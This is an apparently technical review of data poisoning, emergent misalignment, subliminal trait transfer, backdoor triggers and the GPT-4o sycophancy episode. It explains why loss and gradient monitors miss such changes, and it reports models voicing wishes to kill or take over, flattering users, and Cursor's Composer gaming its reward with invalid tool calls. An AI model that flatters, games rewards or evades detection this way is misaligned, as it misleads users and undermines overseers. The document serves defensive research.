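*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) examines which attacks a continual learner can withstand in principle. It covers learners that, like EWC, minimise the loss on the current task plus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. The operator chooses how strong the penalty is in each direction. The attacker knows the model and the current data, which makes it much stronger than the attacker in single-task poisoning. A defence succeeds if the model's error is certain to approach zero as the number of tasks grows.

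Their impossibility proof needs only one weight. Let w* be its correct value, and let each task supply a noisy measurement y(t) of w*. The learner mixes each measurement with its previous estimate:

w(t) = c(t)·w(t−1) + (1 − c(t))·y(t)

A value of c(t) near 1 means that the learner resists change. Now the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every measurement. After T tasks, the average error is

Δ + c(1)·c(2)·…·c(T)·(w(0) − w* − Δ)

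If the product of the c(t) approaches zero, the learner forgets its starting value and learns the false value, which is off by Δ. Otherwise, part of the initial error remains forever, even without an attack.

Measurements of a true value of 1 with 0.5 added look exactly like uncorrupted measurements of 1.5. As with the slab filter, the operator needs evidence from outside the data stream to tell them apart.

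The proof uses an attacker who poisons every task, and it covers only this type of learner. If the attacker poisoned a tenth of the tasks, an evenly weighted average would still be wrong by a tenth of Δ. A median of the tasks' values could limit the error however large Δ was, but the operator would have to store values from earlier tasks.

Random noise with no consistent direction is easier to withstand because it tends to cancel out. But averaging over T tasks reduces its variance by at most a factor of T, so noise whose variance grows in proportion to T never disappears. The table gives the results for all combinations. "Limited" means the strength of each attack grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

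| Tasks poisoned | Strength of each attack | Type of change | Can the error be made to approach zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Consistent shift | No guarantee |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Shift or noise | No guarantee |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Shift or noise | Yes |
| A constant share | Limited | Noise only | Yes |

Slow semantic manipulation belongs in the first row, since it consists of many small changes in the same direction.

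### Comparing two successive changes

When the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, the operator can try to find and discard them. The length of the latest weight change doesn't reliably show whether a task is poisoned. In the one-weight example, let c be 0.9 and the correct value 1. A poisoned measurement of 3 moves an uncorrupted model's weight from 1 to 1.2. An honest measurement of 1 moves a corrupted model's weight from 3 to 2.8. Both changes have length 0.2, even though the first moves the weight away from the correct value and the second moves it closer.

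Hu and Duan resolve this with task-to-task verification, which combines the last two changes so that the model's earlier history cancels out. With one weight and a constant c, their score reduces to

d(t) = |(w(t) − w(t−1)) − c·(w(t−1) − w(t−2))| / (1 − c)

Substituting the update rule gives the score d(t) = |y(t) − y(t−1)|, the absolute difference between the last two measurements. If the corrupted model receives two honest measurements, it moves from 3 to 2.8 and then to 2.62, and the score is 0. If the sound model receives an honest measurement and then the poisoned one, the score is 2. With many weights, matrices replace c, and the score covers only directions that both tasks contain information about.

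A high score shows that two neighbouring tasks are inconsistent but not which one is bad, so the system discards both. A long run of equally shifted tasks, or a sudden and lasting concept drift, produces a high score only at its start, because the tasks after that point are consistent with each other.

The guarantee applies only when all tasks have the same correct weights, the model is linear, the attacker alters only the labels, and the operator knows the variance of the ordinary noise. Single-task poisoning involves just one bad task, but Pawlak and colleagues' tasks contained different classes, so the weights for neighbouring tasks would differ even when both tasks were clean.

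The guarantee is also of little use for short sequences. With one weight, 100 tasks and a 5% chance of any false alarm, the general threshold is about 63 standard deviations of the noise. Ten attacks just below this threshold could shift an evenly weighted average by about 6 standard deviations. If the noise is known to be normally distributed, a threshold of about 5 standard deviations is enough.

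In their experiments, Hu and Duan used a simpler rule that flagged any score more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five. They split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at random into 100 tasks and poisoned ten. The rule caught every attack, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. But the CIFAR-100 attack added 10 to each of the 768 numbers describing every picture, a change so large that a norm filter on the inputs would probably have caught it too. The rule also compares each score only with recent ones, so an attacker could avoid detection by raising the scores gradually.

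If the attacker adds limited noise to every task, discarding the poisoned tasks would leave nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan adjust the penalty at each task to protect the directions in which noise would do the most harm. This defence does not report attacks, and it requires an estimate of how strong they can be. The proof that it learns faster than an EWC-type penalty also assumes that the vulnerable directions stay the same over time.

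On CIFAR-100, the method kept accuracy higher under constant attack than EWC or iCaRL, which stores old images. iCaRL did better than EWC when ten of the 100 tasks were poisoned, but it did much worse when the attacker could poison all of them.

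## Fine-tuning data that changes a language model's behaviour

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it a new skill or style. The poisoned tasks in the last section made image classifiers less accurate, but a language model can learn its new task well and still start behaving badly in situations the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

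Betley and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes, and the model then said in answers to unrelated questions that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) built cleaner datasets for studying the effect, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports.

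Researchers usually ask the fine-tuned model harmless questions and have a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model, the data and the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues' rate of 20% comes from eight questions selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

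Later papers report higher rates with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from zero to 40.7% in Llama-3.3-70B after fine-tuning on risky financial data. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the extreme-sports recommendations and measured rates of 7.4% to 26.4%. When they trained the same models on harmless answers to the same prompts, the rate stayed below 0.5%.

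In these cases, most or all of the training examples are harmful, a person who read them could often tell, and training takes only tens or hundreds of steps. If the loss and the gradient norm gave a clear sign of changing behaviour, it should be easier to find here than in cases of slow manipulation or of a few bad examples among many good ones.

### When the behaviour changes

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. Since any fine-tuning can make a model's answers slightly worse, they compared each model with a copy they had trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so with both random seeds.

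The models that became misaligned did so after learning most of the insecure-coding skill. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, while its answers to other questions were still about as well aligned as those of the copy trained on secure code. Those answers deteriorated sharply afterwards. The affected runs had learned an average of 93% of the skill by the last checkpoint before significant misalignment.

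This order of events is a problem for a loss monitor because the loss falls mainly while a model is learning its task, so most of the fall would probably be over before the behaviour changed. An operator would see an ordinary learning curve that had begun to flatten. The timing also varied with the random seed. The last safe checkpoint of Qwen3-235B was at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other, when the model had learned only 75% of the skill.

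Schreiber and Goldstein cite a similar result by Arnold and Lörch (2025), whose *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* splits the change in a model's answers into components such as style and alignment. Alignment changed last and made up only about 3% of the total change. Even a direct measure of how much the model's answers had changed would therefore have mostly reflected style.

After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 open models gave misaligned answers, starting when they had learned 39% of the task on average. Schreiber and Goldstein describe emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of overtraining and recommend stopping early to prevent it, but none of these models could learn 90% of the task and remain aligned. That description fits the code experiments much better. Part of the difference between the medical and code results comes from the test, which includes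 questions about safety and harm that reckless medical advice affects directly.

A single behavioural test can also miss the change. In the code experiments, 15 runs showed general misalignment or gave more false answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but only 5 did both.

### The loss and the size of the weight change

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the loss or the size of the weight change can identify misaligned checkpoints. They used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The additional weights define a change ΔW to each affected weight matrix, so ‖ΔW‖ is the length of the task vector.

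The researchers saved a checkpoint every ten steps and called it dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. For each model, they used runs on four datasets to learn how a signal relates to the misalignment rate. They then applied this relationship to runs on three new datasets. Those runs had 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

When the monitor received the training loss, it missed 47.0% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 15.9% of the safe ones. It did about as badly with the total length of the weight change, missing 50.2% and flagging 16.7%. When it received the length of the change in each layer separately, it missed 17.1% and flagged 10.8%. The total length therefore discards useful information about which layers changed.

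If only ten of 1,000 checkpoints were dangerous, the operator could expect about five correct alarms from the loss and 157 false ones. The researchers had labelled runs from which to learn what a dangerous loss looks like, which made detection easier. However, they used the loss at a single step, which is noisier than an average over several steps. Averaging still cannot solve the main problem, because a model can reach a low loss by learning either harmless arithmetic or harmful advice.

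A monitor based on the model's internal activations (discussed in a later section) missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. The change was therefore detectable from the activations, even though it barely showed in the loss or the total weight change.

### The gradient norm during misalignment

None of the seven alternatives in that comparison used the gradient norm. Turner and colleagues had studied the onset of emergent misalignment and reported a clear spike in the gradient norm, along with a sudden turn in the direction of the trained weights. If such a spike reliably accompanied the onset of misalignment, an operator could use it as an alarm without asking the model any questions.

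In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the model on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, in three phases of about 700 steps each. The main sequence used risky answers, then safe answers, then risky answers again. They recorded the gradient norm throughout and regularly tested the model with eight harmless questions, drawing 50 answers to each.

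The gradient norm had an isolated spike around step 200, which Rao and colleagues call spurious, and further spikes around steps 700 and 1,400, where the data changed. The share of misaligned answers rose soon after the first risky phase began, and the researchers found no reliable match between the gradient norm and the behaviour. They also looked for the sudden turn in the trained weights and found one near step 200 in the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers or recur in the later phases.

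An alarm for gradient spikes would have gone off three times during this run. The first, at step 200, would have had no clear cause, and the second, at step 700, would have coincided with the arrival of safe data that repaired the model. Only the third, at step 1,400, would have coincided with harmful data. The alarm would have missed the first harmful data because the run began with them, leaving no earlier gradient level for comparison.

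The average gradient norm looks slightly more useful, since it was lower in the safe phase than in the risky ones. Rao and colleagues suggest that harmful training may require larger updates because the model resists misalignment, but the difference may reflect answer length more than harm. The safe answers were originally much longer than the risky ones, and longer answers tend to produce smaller gradients, as the next experiment shows.

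The researchers had already drawn one wrong conclusion because the safe and risky answers differed in length. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and further risky training no longer misaligned it. After they shortened the safe answers to match the risky ones, risky training misaligned the realigned model again. These results come from one model and mainly one dataset, so they do not rule out gradient spikes during emergent misalignment in other cases, but they show that an operator cannot rely on a spike to detect it.

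### Filtering samples by gradient norm

The gradient norms of individual samples are more informative than the norm of a whole batch. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, used them to investigate which samples are responsible when fine-tuning on entirely harmless data weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. Each run used 3,000 samples, which they chose either at random, from those with the largest gradient norms, or from those closest to the median norm. They then sent the models 520 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of responses that a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

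| Model | Before fine-tuning | Median gradients | Random samples | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 5.8% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 15.1% |

The number of samples was the same in every run, so the difference came from which samples the model saw. Bach and colleagues turned this result into a filter, which treats each batch as follows:

1. Compute the loss of every sample, and discard samples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch mean. About 68% remain.
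2. Compute the gradient of each remaining sample separately, and take its norm.
3. Find the median norm, and train only on the samples closest to it, up to a fifth of the original batch.

The filter lowered the attack success rate in three models that learned four tasks in succession: Dolly, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, the rate fell from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3-4B. Training on a random fifth of the data gave 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%, so training on less data does not fully explain the benefit. Average task scores with the filter were about the same as without it, or higher. Computing a separate gradient for each sample made training take about 50% longer.

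Gradient clipping worked much less well than the filter. With the best of the three limits the researchers tried, 0.5, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B was still 31.2%. The model still learns from a clipped sample, whereas the filter removes the sample altogether.

Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 Dolly samples and found that those with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group and 202 for the smallest-gradient group. Many of the filtered samples were classification tasks or questions with brief factual answers, and they were not obviously dangerous. The models had learned to give long answers, so a one-word answer produced a high loss per token and a large gradient. A high gradient norm here mostly indicates an unfamiliar format, and a filter on answer length might remove many of the same samples.

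Under this explanation, harmful data could also pass the filter. A fluent paragraph of bad financial advice has the length and style that the model predicts, so its gradient could be close to the median. The filter always keeps the samples nearest the median, whatever they contain, so if every sample in a batch gives bad advice, the model still trains on some of them. The filter also has no fixed reference for detecting a gradual change in the data, because it computes the median from the current batch.

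Moderate gradients did some damage even on harmless data. The filtered runs had attack success rates of 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.3% for Llama, well above the original models' 2.1% and 3.2%. Choosing the samples with the smallest gradients reduced the rates to 8.4% and 13.3%, but lowered the average task score by 0.8 and 1.9 points. The model can't learn without some gradient, and moderate steps in the same direction add up.

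The damage may also stay hidden until it is large. Bach and colleagues build on work by Peng and colleagues (2024), who found that aligned models lie in a "safety basin", a region of weights in which small random changes hardly affect refusals. Refusals collapse abruptly at the edge of the basin. If the weights moved slowly towards that edge, the attack success rate would hardly change for a long time. Churina and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their experiments, where preferences for false facts changed little and then flipped.

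The filter preserved refusals, but that does not show it would prevent emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues ran a standard test of harmful requests on their misaligned models and found no strong signal, because the models had changed mainly in how they answered harmless questions. An operator therefore needs to test responses to both harmful requests and harmless questions.

### Traits hidden in ordinary-looking data

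The harmful datasets described so far all had content that a careful reader could question. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that one model can pass a trait to another through data that has no visible connection to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual set-up. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically names the cat.

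Inheriting a favourite animal is harmless, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists misalignment among the traits that student models can inherit, even after researchers have filtered every semantic trace of the trait out of the training data. Neither reading the numbers in that data nor filtering it for harmful topics would help an operator.

The original explanation assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. A linear model illustrates it. Let the student predict w·x for an input x, and let the teacher, whose weights differ from the student's by a small vector d, predict (w + d)·x. If the student learns to imitate the teacher with the loss ½(d·x)², its update is

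η·(d·x)·x

The dot product of this update with d is η·(d·x)², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student towards the teacher or at a right angle to the difference between them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a corresponding result for a single, sufficiently small gradient step in networks.

The same formulas show why the loss would be a poor way to detect corruption. If d is ten times shorter, the gradient is ten times smaller and the loss is a hundred times smaller. When a teacher differs only slightly from the student, the student already predicts the teacher's data almost as well as the teacher does. In a list of numbers, most of the remaining loss comes from the unpredictability of the numbers themselves, which is unrelated to cats.

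The transferred signal is also concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that transfer depends on "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Masking these tokens during training mostly removed the effect. Because they are rare, they have almost no weight in a loss averaged over all tokens.

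Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between two model families, Qwen and OLMo, for three animals. Qwen students trained on OLMo's numbers named cats 1.2% of the time, dogs 5.2% and tigers 2.6%, all below their rates before training. Transfer from Qwen to OLMo was also absent or negligible. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share starting weights, and notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal.

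*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts the strict version of this condition. It reports transfer between models that do not share starting weights, training text, size or architecture, although transfer sometimes worked in only one direction. These experiments used base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants, while the failed transfers between Qwen and OLMo involved chat models. A shared origin therefore seems helpful for transfer but not necessary. The same study found the effect without low-rank adapters, which conflicts with the claim in the title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

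For an online learner, having a closely related teacher is the most worrying condition and the easiest to meet. The model only has to train on answers generated by its own earlier versions or by another model with the same base. If that teacher has acquired an unwanted preference, ordinary-looking answers on other subjects could pass it on.

The data look ordinary from the start, but the student changes gradually. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) attributes the transfer to a small, consistent bias in the teacher's outputs, whose effects accumulate and move the student's weights in one direction. The direction of the weight change can therefore provide information that its length does not. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify an acquired trait by comparing the student's LoRA update with directions that correspond to words in the base model.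 This method requires neither the teacher nor the training data.

### A few hundred documents in a large corpus

An attacker can also hide by supplying very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a string of random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

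One hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Without the trigger, the models produced normal text.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

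420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

If each poisoned token adds 5 to the loss, the mean loss over the whole run rises by 0.0000016 × 5 = 0.000008. One unit of the K2 Team's z-score was 0.012, which is 1,500 times as large.

The effect on a single batch is larger but still tiny. In a batch of the size used for the K2 Team's largest model, one poisoned document of 1,680 tokens would raise the loss by 0.00025 and its z-score by about 0.02.

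Adding up small deviations across batches would not let the monitor detect the attack in time. If an attacker put one document into every batch and the ordinary fluctuation were 0.012, the shift would be 0.02 standard deviations. By the formula for the shortest achievable delay, detecting that shift at one false alarm per 1,000 batches would take roughly 32,000 batches, but the attacker would finish after 250.

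The assumed figure of 5 is probably too low for this attack. Random tokens are unpredictable, so if the model chooses among 200,000 possible tokens, the best achievable loss on them is log 200,000 ≈ 12.2. Doubling the estimate would make no difference to an alarm on the batch average. But an operator who recorded each document's loss could probably find these documents easily, along with other unreadable text from the web. Poisoned documents written in fluent language would be much harder to find this way.

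Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the density of poisoned samples. When half of a batch was poisoned, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total than when a tenth was. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. If so, spreading the poisoned samples thinly lets the attack succeed with fewer of them and makes it less visible in the loss.

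The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on how many poisoned samples the attack needed. Handling more traffic therefore does not protect an online learner by diluting the poison. Further training on clean data did weaken the German backdoor, but slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned samples had been mixed in.

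These attacks are examples of small data and not of slow change, because the model's ordinary answers do not shift step by step.

Diluted harmful data can have a similar effect without a deliberate trigger. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who either mixed harmless data into data that cause emergent misalignment or fine-tuned the misaligned model on harmless data afterwards. General tests no longer showed the misalignment, but it remained on prompts that resembled the harmful training examples. A model trained partly on insecure code might pass a set of everyday questions and still give misaligned answers to questions laid out like programming tasks.

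## The GPT-4o update that made the assistant flatter its users

The harmful fine-tuning data in the last section taught bad behaviour through examples that an operator could read. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the scores favour the wrong answers, the model can get worse even though nobody added bad text to its training data.

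This probably happened to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, in April 2025. An update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Outsiders know about the update mainly from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Neither contains loss or gradient curves, so the case cannot show how those signals behaved.

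OpenAI trained a new version of the model, partly on feedback from ordinary users about what they liked, and released it as a single update. The model did not learn after every conversation. Researchers have studied how people could deliberately manipulate a model through user feedback, but no attacker was involved in this case.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

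OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure, for example, whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates their effects.

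Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.10 more reward than a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.04 towards flattery. The honest answer still gets more reward with any one or two of the changes, but with all three combined, the flattering answer gets 0.02 more. Testing each change separately would not reveal this.

### What OpenAI knew before the release

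Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results with the old version. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

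OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but its release process had no test for it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a vague warning against good scores and satisfied users. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

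The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because the update had just trained the model to earn better user ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with preferences between answers and usage patterns. If users' ratings favour flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training and in the test. The testers' judgement was more independent because it did not depend on those ratings. Their vague complaint did not have to block the release by itself, but it could have prompted OpenAI to write a targeted test.

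OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some versions early, and to count long-term user satisfaction more heavily in its feedback signals.

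### A slight preference for flattery

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can turn a small bias in ratings into a large change in behaviour. RLHF first trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. It then trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour.

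Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model has two possible answers. The honest answer points out the main flaw and the flattering one praises the plan. In direct comparisons, 55% of users prefer the flattering answer. The standard reward model expresses this as a difference in reward of

log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20

Let the honest answer's reward be 0 and the flattering answer's 0.20. If the starting model flatters with probability p, the ideal result of training is a model for which

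odds of flattery = p/(1 − p) · e^(0.20·β)

Here β is the strength of the optimisation (how much the reward counts relative to the penalty). The table starts from p = 20%.

| Strength β | Flattering answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.13 |
| 20 | 93% | 0.19 |

The users were almost evenly divided, but strong optimisation produces a model that nearly always flatters. The average reward rises throughout, so the run looks more successful as the model gets worse. The reward column would be exactly the same if 55% of users had preferred the honest answer and the model had started with 20% honest answers, so an operator cannot tell from the reward whether the model is learning to flatter or to be honest.

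The reward model's loss has the same problem. A reward model that rates both answers equally has a loss of 0.693 on these comparisons. Learning the users' preference for flattery lowers the loss to 0.688, while favouring the honest answer by the same margin would raise it to 0.708, because the loss is measured against the users' votes.

The gradient is not a clear warning sign either. If we ignore the penalty, the slope of the average reward with respect to the log-odds of flattery is 0.20·p·(1 − p), where p is the probability of a flattering answer. The slope rises from 0.03 at the start to 0.05 when the two answers are equally likely, then falls to about 0.01 when 93% of answers are flattering. Learning a useful habit with the same reward difference would produce the same rise and fall.

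### How often feedback favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such reward differences are. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward made sycophancy more common on these questions and less common on the others, where the reward favoured correcting the user.

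They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since people who hold a false belief may prefer answers that agree with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. The conjecture is plausible, but they did not test it.

Agreement can also be the right response, for instance when the user is correct, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three public datasets of human preferences. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from different models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people from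 five countries.

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of comparisons in the first two collections, slightly more than in the business-plan example. But much of this preference came from comparisons where the user's claim was valid. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favor of the more agreeable response was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So whether human feedback rewards flattery depends on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge.

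Replacing people with an automated judge does not guarantee better feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model using scoring rules that either emphasised or suppressed those values. After 1,000 steps, the rules that emphasised them had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The effect was modest, and randomly chosen values also shifted behaviour in both directions.

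In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

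This evidence fits the mechanism in the example, because the effect of a biased reward depends on how often the model already flatters. With β = 20, a model that initially flatters in 0.1% of cases would reach only about 5%, compared with 93% for the model in the table. Earlier training can therefore create the habit that biased feedback later strengthens. The results also don't contradict OpenAI's explanation, which concerns why one version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the previous one. The open models had not gone through repeated updates based on a live service's ratings.

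### Measuring sycophancy before a release

Yang and colleagues used three tests, each for a different kind of sycophancy. SycEval counts how often the model abandons correct answers to mathematical and medical questions when given increasingly forceful rebuttals. A test by Perez and colleagues counts how often the model adopts a user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology. ELEPHANT examines personal advice, for example whether the model accepts a questionable premise or reassures someone whom other people judged to be in the wrong. The table gives the scores for one model, SmolLM3, where higher means more sycophantic.

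| Test | After pre-training | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (rebuttals) | 65.9% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| Perez (opinions) | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| ELEPHANT (advice) | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.5% |

A developer who looked only at SycEval would conclude that training had made the model less sycophantic, but the other tests show a large increase. The pre-trained model's scores are less comparable because it needed a different prompt format. GPT-4o's reported failures were closer to the behaviour ELEPHANT measures, and a test based on disputed arithmetic might have missed them.

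Information about the user can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 prompts labelled for whether the user's claim deserves agreement. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A release test that always starts with an empty memory could therefore underestimate sycophancy among regular users. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse in GPT-4o, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

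For its next major model, OpenAI measured sycophancy on a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4o scores 0.145 and the two main GPT-5 models score 0.052 and 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the faster GPT-5 model gave sycophantic answers less often than GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Unlike thumbs-up counts, these figures measure sycophancy directly.

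OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. Shapira and colleagues propose a similar correction, which subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop training from making them more common. In the business-plan example, the penalty would be 0.20, and the share of flattering answers would stay at 20%. But a model can learn to exploit a detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a false claim indirectly. A release check that uses the same detector will repeat those mistakes, so the check should include prompts and graders not used in training.

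OpenAI has since widened its tests to cover emotional reliance. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes tests that use long conversations with simulated users, which can reveal problems that a single answer does not. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the self-harm part of these tests. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers in its online experiments, so it released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the difference. As in April 2025, a warning conflicted with the results of an online test, but this time the online test checked for bad answers and the warning came from a measured score.

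### Models retrained repeatedly on user reactions

Some deployed models go through this cycle many times. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta refined its social chat models over 15 generations, using data that included real user traffic. In week-long A/B tests between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight newly deployed models increased user engagement. Instruction violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But engagement has the same weakness as thumbs-up ratings, because flattery may increase it.

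Cursor's coding model Composer is a more recent case, with much faster updates. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. Cursor can release a checkpoint as often as every five hours, so it could release up to about 19 in the roughly four days between the start of OpenAI's release and the start of its rollback.

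Composer twice learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

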